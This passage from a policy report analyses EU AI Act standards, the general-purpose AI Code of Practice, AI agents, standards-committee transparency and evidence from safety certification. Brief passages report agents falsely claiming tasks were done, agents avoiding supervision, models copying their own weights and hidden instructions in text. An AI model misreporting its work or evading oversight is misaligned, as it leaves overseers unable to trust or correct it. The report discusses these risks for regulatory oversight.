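But the provider's conflict of interest is more direct. The provider sets the limit for acceptable risk, chooses many of the tests, judges the results and profits if the system passes. Job applicants cannot protect themselves by choosing another tool, because the employer chooses it. An outside assessor would at least make the provider explain its decisions to someone whose job does not depend on the launch.

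Self-assessment is a reasonable starting point while notified bodies are scarce, but it will be harder to justify as their number grows. Article 43(6) lets the Commission require outside assessment for other listed uses without a full new law. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Recruitment would be a good early candidate because it affects so many people.

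### Market surveillance after sale

A market surveillance authority normally makes the first outside check of a self-assessed system, after the system is on sale. The authority can demand the technical documentation, get access to data, test the system and, under stricter conditions, inspect its source code. It can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Breaches of most provider duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small firms.

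A rejected applicant can complain to the authority without proving that the CV-ranking tool discriminated. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the company's compliance documents through the authority. This matters because an equality body that sees several complaints may find a pattern that no single applicant could notice.

National authorities will supervise most providers. Germany plans to give most of this work to its Federal Network Agency. TÜV-Verband welcomes the plan in *KI-MIG* and calls for capacity to be built up quickly. The association represents testing companies, which would benefit from more outside assessment, but an authority does need specialists to read these files. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. If the CV company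 uses another firm's model, it remains under national supervision.

To check how well self-assessment works, authorities could pick registered systems at random, repeat some of the providers' tests and publish how often they get the same results. They would learn little from complaints alone, since most applicants do not know how a tool ranked them. The published findings would give the Commission evidence for deciding whether recruitment tools should continue to be self-assessed.

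## Do the standards cover general-purpose models and AI agents?

The company with the CV-ranking tool may well build it on a large language model from another firm. The standards in the 2025 request apply to the tool, because recruitment is a high-risk use, but not to the model inside it. The AI Act sets separate duties for such models, and a code of practice is currently used in place of a standard. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, fall under the standards if their use is high-risk, but the drafts do not cover some of the main risks agents pose.

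### Models, systems and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission explains that a model is a component, and becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A chatbot and a CV-ranking tool that use the same general-purpose language model are therefore two separate systems.

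The most capable models can also pose "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, according to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

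Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

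These duties began on 2 August 2025, more than two years before those for high-risk recruitment tools. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It first used its enforcement powers that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests came a few weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at large AI companies.

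The CV company does not take on these duties just by using someone else's model. It must get the model's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. It would become a model provider only if it retrained the model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, according to Commission guidelines described in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Few makers of hiring software could afford retraining on that scale.

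### A code of practice instead of a standard

The Commission could have requested standards on these duties, because Article 40(2) of the Act provides for requests that cover them "as applicable", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. But all ten subjects in the 2025 request concern high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk "in accordance with standardised protocols", as quoted in INNOQ's *Obligations for Providers of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, yet no harmonised standard contains such a protocol.

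The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill the gap in the standards. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems, at present | General-purpose models |
| Authors | Experts in JTC 21, who mostly take part through national bodies | 13 independent experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed |
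| Approval | National members vote, then the Commission assesses and cites it | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged it adequate |
| Who uses it | Any provider, without signing anything | Model providers that sign it |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |
| Speed | Normally three to five years to write | About a year to write, with a review at least every two years |

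More than 1,400 people and organisations took part in drafting the Code, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions. According to the European Commission, enforcement for providers that sign will focus on whether they keep to the Code. In the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Signing the Code does not give a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* states in one table that the Code does give this presumption. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

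*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. It still has the same legal duties but must justify its own methods for meeting them.

### What the safety chapter asks for

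The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments. The provider first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk, and must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The provider then identifies the risks, including some that the Code requires every signatory to assess, and works out how each could lead to harm.

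For each risk, the provider normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. In an invented example, a model might reach the first tier if it can explain published research on dangerous viruses, and the second if it can guide a novice through making one. The provider decides in advance what protection each tier requires, and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

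The provider may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for the limits of its tests. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protection and assess the risks again. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

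The results go into a report that the AI Office usually receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report must describe each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update the report every six months. The provider also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to another computer.

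Like the draft standard on risk management, the Code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. But the AI Office receives the provider's reasons around the time of release, whereas the CV company can keep its file to itself until an authority asks for it. In this respect, the voluntary Code provides more outside scrutiny than the standards for high-risk recruitment systems.

Some of the Code's commitments are hard to interpret. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on just one of them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who in a company manages systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. Guidance like this can make the Code more precise without redrafting it, but the Commission and the AI Board have approved only the Code itself as a way to demonstrate compliance.

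### Are standards for models planned?

The Commission eventually intends to have standards for general-purpose models, but wants to see how the Code of Practice works first. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that this delay could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission does not appear to have requested such standards since then.

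International committees started earlier. In February 2026 ETUC reported that ISO and IEC members had approved a new project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. It will define test methods, performance criteria and ways to reduce bias, and cover security and responsible use. Members were also voting on a project on how to assess whether an AI system produces correct results.

ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, was much closer to publication in March 2026. It covers attacks such as hidden instructions in text that a model reads, but contains only guidance. The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they do.

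This work could be useful in Europe before any harmonised standard exists, because under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A good ISO test method could therefore help a model provider show that it follows the Code, although it would give no presumption of conformity.

### Why agents are harder to assess

An AI agent breaks a goal into steps, chooses tools such as a calendar or a database, acts through them and adjusts its plan based on the results. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission applies the Act's rules for AI systems and models to agents, but calls its thinking on them "only preliminary".

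Suppose the CV company turns its tool into a recruitment agent. An employer asks it to fill a vacancy, and it searches for candidates, ranks them, questions them by chat, books interviews and sends rejections. The agent is clearly high-risk, and all the requested standards apply. The case is less clear for a general office assistant that an employer happens to ask to sort 60 CVs.

Whether the standards cover a general-purpose model or an agent depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the system choosing job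 applicants. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) points out that the guidelines also treat agents that supply information to a decision-making system as part of one combined system.

The guidelines are not binding, but they close an obvious loophole. They also leave makers of general assistants to choose between meeting the high-risk duties and giving up uses that customers want. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends blocking any excluded use technically as well as prohibiting it in the contract. Technical blocking would be difficult for recruitment, because an assistant that can summarise documents can usually summarise CVs.

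Agents are also hard to test. An agent that can choose among 10 tools at each of 6 steps has a million possible sequences of actions for a single task, so the provider can test only a sample. The provider still has to show that the agent stays within the limits it has assessed, even though the agent may take different actions each time it does the same task.

To be useful, an agent's log also has to show why the agent dropped one plan for another and which piece of information led it to reject a candidate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished a task when the computer's files showed otherwise. The logging system therefore can't rely on the agent's own account and has to check what happened, for instance whether the calendar contains the interview that the agent claims to have booked.

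Human oversight can come too late, because a recruiter who reviews the agent's work on Friday cannot unsend a rejection from Monday. The provider could require approval before actions that are hard to reverse, but if the agent asks 200 times a day, the recruiter will probably stop reading the requests. An agent may also have learned during training to avoid supervision, and could do so even when instructed not to. It is safer to limit its access with controls outside the agent. An agent that only needs to read applications by email should have no technical means of sending or deleting messages.

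### What the drafts leave uncovered

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that the draft standards only partly cover AI agents. They address attempts to gain excessive access and the general problem of supervising a system that acts on its own, but they omit three kinds of risk.

| Risk | Example with the recruitment agent | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that delegate to other agents | It asks a second agent to check references, which asks a third to search social media | Nobody may have assessed how the third agent affects applicants |
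| Memory that builds up between tasks | It remembers which candidates a manager rejected and starts to favour similar people to those hired | Its behaviour moves away from what the provider tested |
| Tools that the agent finds for itself | It discovers an online personality test and sends it to candidates | The provider never assessed the test and has no contract with its maker |

The third risk also exposes a gap in the law. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, but a provider cannot make an agreement with a supplier that its agent has not yet chosen. The company that runs the personality test may have no duties of its own under the Act.

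The analysis uses a survey by Kim and colleagues that divides threats from agents into five categories, and finds that the standards address only two of them in substance: hidden instructions and excessive access. It also cites a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

The count may be somewhat out of date. The analysis uses working documents from January 2026, and because of confidentiality rules, much of the standards' expected content had to be inferred from the Act itself. JTC 21 has since reorganised or rewritten several of the drafts. However, delegation, memory and tools that agents choose themselves are not among the ten subjects the Commission requested, so drafters would have to fit them into standards on logging, oversight and security that are already late.

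In its strongest conclusion, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that high-risk agents cannot meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways the provider cannot trace, because the provider cannot show that the agent on the market still behaves like the one it assessed. This seems right, but the requirements will not apply to agents used in recruitment until December 2027, and agents sold before then are exempt unless their design changes. A provider could argue that an agent that has only accumulated memories still has its original design, which would exempt some of the systems that most need checking.

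### Should standards for frontier AI wait?

The main argument for waiting is that current tests are poor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that many benchmarks for language models do not match real uses, and that developers often have another language model grade the answers, despite its known biases. For groups of agents, results are hard to reproduce and there are almost no validated tests. There is therefore little accepted practice to put in a standard. A poor test would also do more harm in a cited standard than in the Code, because following a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity.

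A small number of tests can establish little about how an agent will behave. Suppose a developer asks an agent 20 times to do something forbidden, and it refuses every time. By the formula that medical device makers use for inspections, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the agent would comply less than about 14 per cent of the time. Getting that figure below 1 per cent would take 299 refusals in a row, and even those would reveal little about requests the testers did not think of. Researchers call this problem under-elicitation, and the Code's safety margin has to allow for it.

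Supporters of early standards can point to how long standards take to write. If the Commission requested one in early 2027 and the work took the usual three to five years, it would arrive between 2030 and 2032. The experts who wrote the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025, and newer models have already overtaken all three. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the training threshold within a few years, far more than the 5 to 15 providers they had in mind. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the AI Office will have to compare many reports based on different tests.

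Companies are also selling agents without waiting for better tests. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 10 per cent of developers reported an outside safety evaluation. Voluntary testing is therefore unlikely to produce the missing methods quickly.

The Commission is right to hold back on pass marks, since any figure it set now would probably be wrong within a year or two. It has less reason to delay a standard on how to run and report an evaluation. Such a standard could require developers to state how many times they ran each test, which tools the model had, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, who or what graded the answers, and how well people did on the same task. The Code already covers much of this but sets no common format. These rules would still be useful as new models appeared, and would make it easier to see which tests work.

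High-risk agents need requirements sooner, because their providers must comply from December 2027 even if the science is not ready. JTC 21 could require providers to fix the list of tools an agent may use, save a copy of its memory at regular intervals, and repeat the relevant tests before adding a tool. Some providers will object that this makes agents less useful, which may be true of a general research assistant, but a recruitment agent does not need to find new ways of testing people without approval.

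## Who decides what the standards say, and who may read them?

JTC 21 makes some choices that have little to do with engineering, such as not requiring providers to consult the people a system affects.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained about this process to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions. It argued that private bodies were writing rules that affect fundamental rights, that a few large companies dominated the work, and that the public could not find out who took part. The Ombudsman has no power over CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was against the Commission, which requests and approves the standards.

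### How much of JTC 21 is industry?

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 per cent of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. But JTC 21 launched its own survey that March, and the European Commission concluded from it that more than half of the experts come from civil society, public authorities or academia, or are "independents".

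No official list shows who employs the experts on JTC 21. The committee's internal platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each person, so outsiders have to identify employers some other way. The committee itself sent participants a questionnaire, which 146 of the 195 eligible people answered.

The two results are closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures put 45 per cent of members outside companies and consultancies, and reclassifying seven or eight people would make that a majority. Those people could easily be the "independents". A self-employed adviser whose clients are technology companies might answer "independent" in a questionnaire, while a campaign group would list them under consultancies. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many independents there were.

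A quarter of the people the survey was meant to cover also did not reply. Suppose 74 of the 146 who did, just over half, were from outside industry. If all 49 who did not reply worked in industry, the share from outside it would be 38 per cent of everyone surveyed. If none of them did, it would be 63 per cent. ETUC warned that the replies might not be fully representative, but the Commission presented the result as true of the whole committee. The survey covered observers as well as members, and JTC 21 now has over 300 experts, so neither count describes everyone involved today.

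I would not use either figure to judge who has the most influence, because in a headcount someone who attends twice a year counts the same as the editor of a draft. Large companies can pay staff to work on a standard for years, and the small drafting group set up in October 2025 gave a few experts more say than the rest. It would be more useful to know who submitted the 1,288 comments on EN 18286 and whose comments changed the text. CEN and CENELEC could publish this by type of organisation without naming anyone.

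The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Both points are true, and a cybersecurity standard written by people who had never defended a system would be of little use. But companies that must follow a standard can gain from a weak one, and the largest can also gain from one so expensive to follow that smaller rivals struggle.

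### Consumers, workers and small firms

The EU funds four organisations to represent interests that are often missing from standards committees. People in the field call them "Annex III organisations", after the annex to Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the criteria for them. The table gives their average yearly EU grants for standards work in all fields, not just AI, and their roles in JTC 21. The figures and roles come from the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

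| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

SBS has the strongest position in theory, because Working Group 2 writes three of the requested standards. But the leader of a working group runs its meetings and looks for consensus, and is not supposed to argue for one side.

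Other civil society groups take part without being on this list. The Commission names 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias. Equality bodies matter for a standard on bias because they know how discrimination cases turn out in practice.

SBS and ETUC also started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. The group meets monthly, and its newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers, has been the best public source on JTC 21's progress. After the survey, the group proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive. ETUC says a summary of the survey results is on JTC 21's public website, but the Commission referred the Ombudsman to the committee's password-protected platform to find the proposals.

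According to the Commission, EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs. The remaining obstacles are the length of the projects, the cost of taking part, the way European and national standards bodies are governed, and a shortage of people who understand standards. The organisations also say that uneven participation at national level weakens them. National members cast the votes, so a trade union expert can persuade the working group and still lose at the enquiry if no union sits on the national committees that decide how to vote. The four organisations also struggle to contribute to international standards, which matters for joint texts such as ISO/IEC 24970 on logging.

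### The two Court rulings

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards, even though a private organisation writes them, because they form part of EU law. The case began when an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier over defective crushed stone, and an Irish court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for that material.

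If a provider and an authority disagreed about what a clause of EN 18286 required, a national court could also ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, as it could with an article of the AI Act.

The ruling also increased the Commission's responsibility. The Court said the Commission subjects the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and confirms that the final texts comply. The Commission says it responded by tightening its checks and moving citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It also lists its handbook on standardisation as an improvement, but the version it cites dates from 2015, the year before the ruling.

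The second case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

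### What an outsider can read

The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, but so far this applies to only one of the AI standards.

| Document | Access for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Cited standard, such as EN 18286 | On request from the Commission, or by buying it |
| Published standard without a citation | Usually by buying it |
| Draft at public enquiry | Through a national standards body, during the comment period |
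| Earlier drafts | None |
| Agendas and minutes | None |
| Experts' names and employers | No official list |

The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, so the 2024 ruling does not cover them. It adds that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, which is a reason to refuse under EU rules on access to documents. But in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

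CEN and CENELEC have their own rules against disclosure. Working documents may be shared only among the bodies involved in the work. Under their code of conduct, experts who pass on information from a meeting may not reveal who else attended or whom those people represent, unless they have consent or the official minutes already include those details.

There are reasonable arguments for some of this secrecy. Experts may compromise more easily if a rival or an employer cannot quote them afterwards, and standards bodies that get part of their income from selling standards don't want near-final drafts circulating for free. Neither reason justifies hiding which organisations are represented. A list of the experts' employers would not reveal what anyone said, and publishing it would probably not reduce sales.

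In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory filed an access request with the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. Yet it later told the Ombudsman that five officials in one unit, and a few elsewhere, could open JTC 21's folders on the platform. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider, so nobody has tested in this case the legal question of whether the Commission "holds" a document that its staff can read on someone else's system.

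The secrecy will cause practical problems too. When a law is unclear, lawyers can look at earlier drafts and parliamentary debates to see what legislators meant. A small company puzzled by a clause in EN 18286 has no such record to consult, while a competitor with an expert on the committee can ask that colleague.

### Selling the standards

Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, and the national standards bodies sell the finished texts. The 2024 ruling obliges the Commission to disclose cited standards, which reduces the value of what the standards bodies sell. It did not abolish copyright or order anyone to stop selling standards.

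The two sides now broadly agree that people should be able to read cited standards without paying, but they disagree on how far this should go. CEN and CENELEC (2025) favour "free readability" combined with copyright protection. A Commission official went further at a hearing in March 2026. According to a summary by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, he said the Court requires standards to be "public, free, and accessible".

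A journalist or a rejected applicant only needs to read a standard on a screen, but an engineering team needs to search it, annotate it and copy its requirements into test plans. If "free readability" meant viewing only, small providers would probably still have to buy the standard.

References between standards add to the cost, because a provider that follows the European logging draft also needs three other documents. Free access to the logging standard would be of limited use if providers still had to buy one of the others, and the 2024 ruling does not clearly cover documents that a cited standard only refers to.

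If free access reduces sales of standards, standards bodies will need more public money or higher fees from participants. Higher fees would push out the small firms and civil society groups that free access is meant to help, so public funding seems the better replacement.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, containing 13 questions for the Commission. Anjinho also asked to inspect documents, including the interim reviews of the drafts and a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

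In January 2025, the European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho challenged this statement in her letter because she found it hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises how companies apply the AI Act. But the Commission maintained that the standards bodies decide the technical content, and that it may not interfere with it as long as the standard meets the law and the procedure is correct.

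As a remedy, Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy. It wanted CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and consultants to disclose their clients. The expert-group rules, which the European Ombudsman had examined in earlier inquiries, provide for agendas and minutes to appear in a public register.

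The Commission rejected the comparison. It said that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that sell AI systems, whose expertise it needs. That objection seems too broad. According to the European Ombudsman's description of the reformed rules, the conflict-of-interest policy applies to individuals appointed in a personal capacity, while organisations must join the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists. JTC 21 could copy the registration and publication rules and still let every AI company take part.

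Anjinho welcomed the reply in April but said important issues remained, and asked for a meeting between her staff and the Commission. She wanted to know whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

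The decision clears the Commission of failing in its administrative duties, but it does not establish that JTC 21's membership is balanced or that the standards protect fundamental rights well. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding.

The Commission helps fund CEN and CENELEC and writes the standardisation requests, which already oblige both organisations to report on how they involve small firms and civil society. In its next request, it could also require them to publish the affiliations of participating experts. The request for joint standards for the AI Act and product laws would be a good place to start, since the Commission must make it anyway.

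### Can a technical committee settle questions of rights?

Standards bodies have written safety rules for decades without much public concern about democracy. But according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a scholarly article on the AI Act, the CE marking will for the first time also attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

Toy safety experts may disagree about how hard a child can pull on a teddy bear's eye, but they can measure it, and they all want to prevent choking. Measurement can't settle whether a CV-ranking tool should have equal error rates or equal precision across groups, and either choice leaves some applicants worse off. In a democracy, people normally expect such choices to come from someone they can vote out, or who at least has to defend them in public, and neither is true of JTC 21's experts.

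*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by BEUC, an umbrella group for consumer organisations, argues that standards bodies should not define ethical values or fundamental rights. It calls for product laws with enough substance to leave those bodies little room for interpretation, and for a check on each new proposal for hidden delegation of lawmaking. The AI Act leaves them a lot of room, because it relies so often on the word "appropriate".

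Defenders of the system have three main replies. The first is that the Commission assesses every standard before citing it. This is a real safeguard, as the many redrafts since February 2025 show. But the Commission says it stays out of technical content, and in AI the technical content often includes value judgements. For example, choosing a fairness metric for a test procedure also means deciding who bears the errors.

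They also rely on the right of member states and the European Parliament to object formally, a right that individuals such as rejected job applicants do not have. It applies only after the Commission has cited the standard, when companies may already have built their procedures around it. The objector must also show that the standard falls short of the law, which is difficult when the law is vague.

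The Ombudsman's opening letter notes that in practice a harmonised standard can be the only way for a company to show that it complies, even though standards are voluntary and a company that dislikes JTC 21's choices can make its own. For facial recognition, a company that doesn't follow the standards must also pay for an outside assessment. The provider chooses which standard to follow, and the people whose CVs its tool ranks have no say.

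None of these replies fully answers the objection, but the objection is also incomplete, because JTC 21 has mostly left the hardest questions, such as which fairness metric to use and how much risk is acceptable, to each provider. That is less democratic than letting the committee decide, since ANEC and ETUC have experts in JTC 21 and anyone can comment at the enquiry, whereas a provider records its choice in a file that outsiders rarely see.

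It would be better if legislators or the Commission settled the few choices that are mainly about values, such as whether providers must consult applicants, and left test methods to JTC 21. The Commission could set out those choices in a standardisation request or, if the legal conditions are met, in common specifications. This would not by itself make the process open, and *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), calls for clearer safeguards on transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy when the Commission writes its own rules.

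### The proposed new regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Other standards organisations could contribute, and companies could use interim results to support their claims of conformity.

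*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and problems of access among the reasons for revising the regulation. The proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and measures to make standards more accessible. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, supports open-source software and welcomes the proposal, which it expects to benefit open-source communities.

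The provision on interim results could undermine the Commission's case for keeping drafts secret. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect before citation. If a company could use an unfinished text as evidence of conformity, that text would have some legal effect, and the reasoning of the 2024 ruling might apply to it.

Opening the system to other organisations could also make representation less balanced. Some of these organisations have little experience of involving consumers or trade unions, and large technology companies are already active in many of them. BEUC wanted the Commission to be able to require experts to draft a harmonised standard only within the European system.

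Small firms are not satisfied either. The association SMEunited warns in a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could limit small firms' role to work that supports EU legislation. In December, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other groups welcomed the proposal's objectives but called for stronger representation of small firms.

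The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. Sweden, for example, only began consulting on it in November, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). JTC 21 will therefore probably finish most of the requested AI standards under the existing rules, and any new openness would come too late for outsiders to see how it wrote them.

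## Is there evidence that such standards make products safer or more trusted?

Nobody can yet measure what the AI standards achieve, because the Commission has cited only one and the duties for high-risk systems have not begun. The closest evidence comes from older standards on quality and workplace safety.

Supporters make four claims for standards, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not |
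|---|---|---|
| Standards prevent harm | Providers that follow one cause less harm than similar providers that don't | A growing number of certificates |
| Outsiders can check the provider's work | Several assessors find the same faults in the same file | A longer file |
| Compliance costs less | Following a standard costs less than proving compliance another way | The total cost of complying with the AI Act |
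| Buyers and the public have grounds for trust | People trust good systems more than bad ones | People trust every marked system more |

### Do certified companies have fewer accidents?

ISO 9001 covers quality management, and OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, covers health and safety at work. Both standards, like EN 18286, prescribe procedures rather than results. Researchers have compared companies certified to these standards with others, but companies that were already well run may be more likely to seek certification.

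Suppose uncertified workplaces have 6 injuries per 100 workers a year and certified ones have 3.6. Certification seems to cut injuries by 40 per cent. A more careful study would compare the certified workplaces with uncertified ones that resembled them beforehand, when both had, say, 5 injuries. If the matched workplaces fell to 4.5 over the same period, the estimated effect of certification would be only the difference between 4.5 and 3.6, which is 20 per cent.

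Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) also estimated that effect with this kind of comparison in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They found that OHSAS 18001 certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent. They also confirmed that safer workplaces were more likely to certify. Matching accounts only for differences researchers can see, and a company might seek a certificate just after hiring a safety-minded director who would have reduced injuries anyway.

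Two other American studies had similar results. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found better safety and higher profitability after certification at 211 listed manufacturers. The gains were larger where operations were complex and so tightly linked that a fault in one step quickly affected the next. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies and found that those adopting ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell only slightly, which is unsurprising because ISO 9001 isn't about worker safety.

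The Spanish evidence is less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which had the certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this simple comparison, the only statistically significant difference was in fatal accidents, where the certified firms had a higher rate. This result is fragile because the averages appear to give each firm equal weight, so one death in a firm with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000. Five or six such deaths would account for the certified firms' entire rate.

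The survey also counted about 37 per cent of firms as certified, which is surprisingly high given that more than half the sample had fewer than 50 employees. The information came from interviews with managers and was checked against other sources only where possible. Some managers may have confused holding the certificate with meeting ordinary legal duties.

Sectors with more minor and serious accidents had a higher share of certified firms. This can be consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces tend to get certified, since builders may need a certificate more than accountants do, while the safest builders are the most likely to get one. Within the Spanish building sector, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at other firms. However, the certified builders were larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer accidents per employee.

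Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suspect that many firms adopt the standard for their image and change little in practice. Their data come from a single survey, so they can't show what happened to firms after certification. The study by Viswanathan and colleagues is better evidence of this, and a moderate reduction in injuries seems plausible when a company takes the standard seriously.

### From injured workers to rejected applicants

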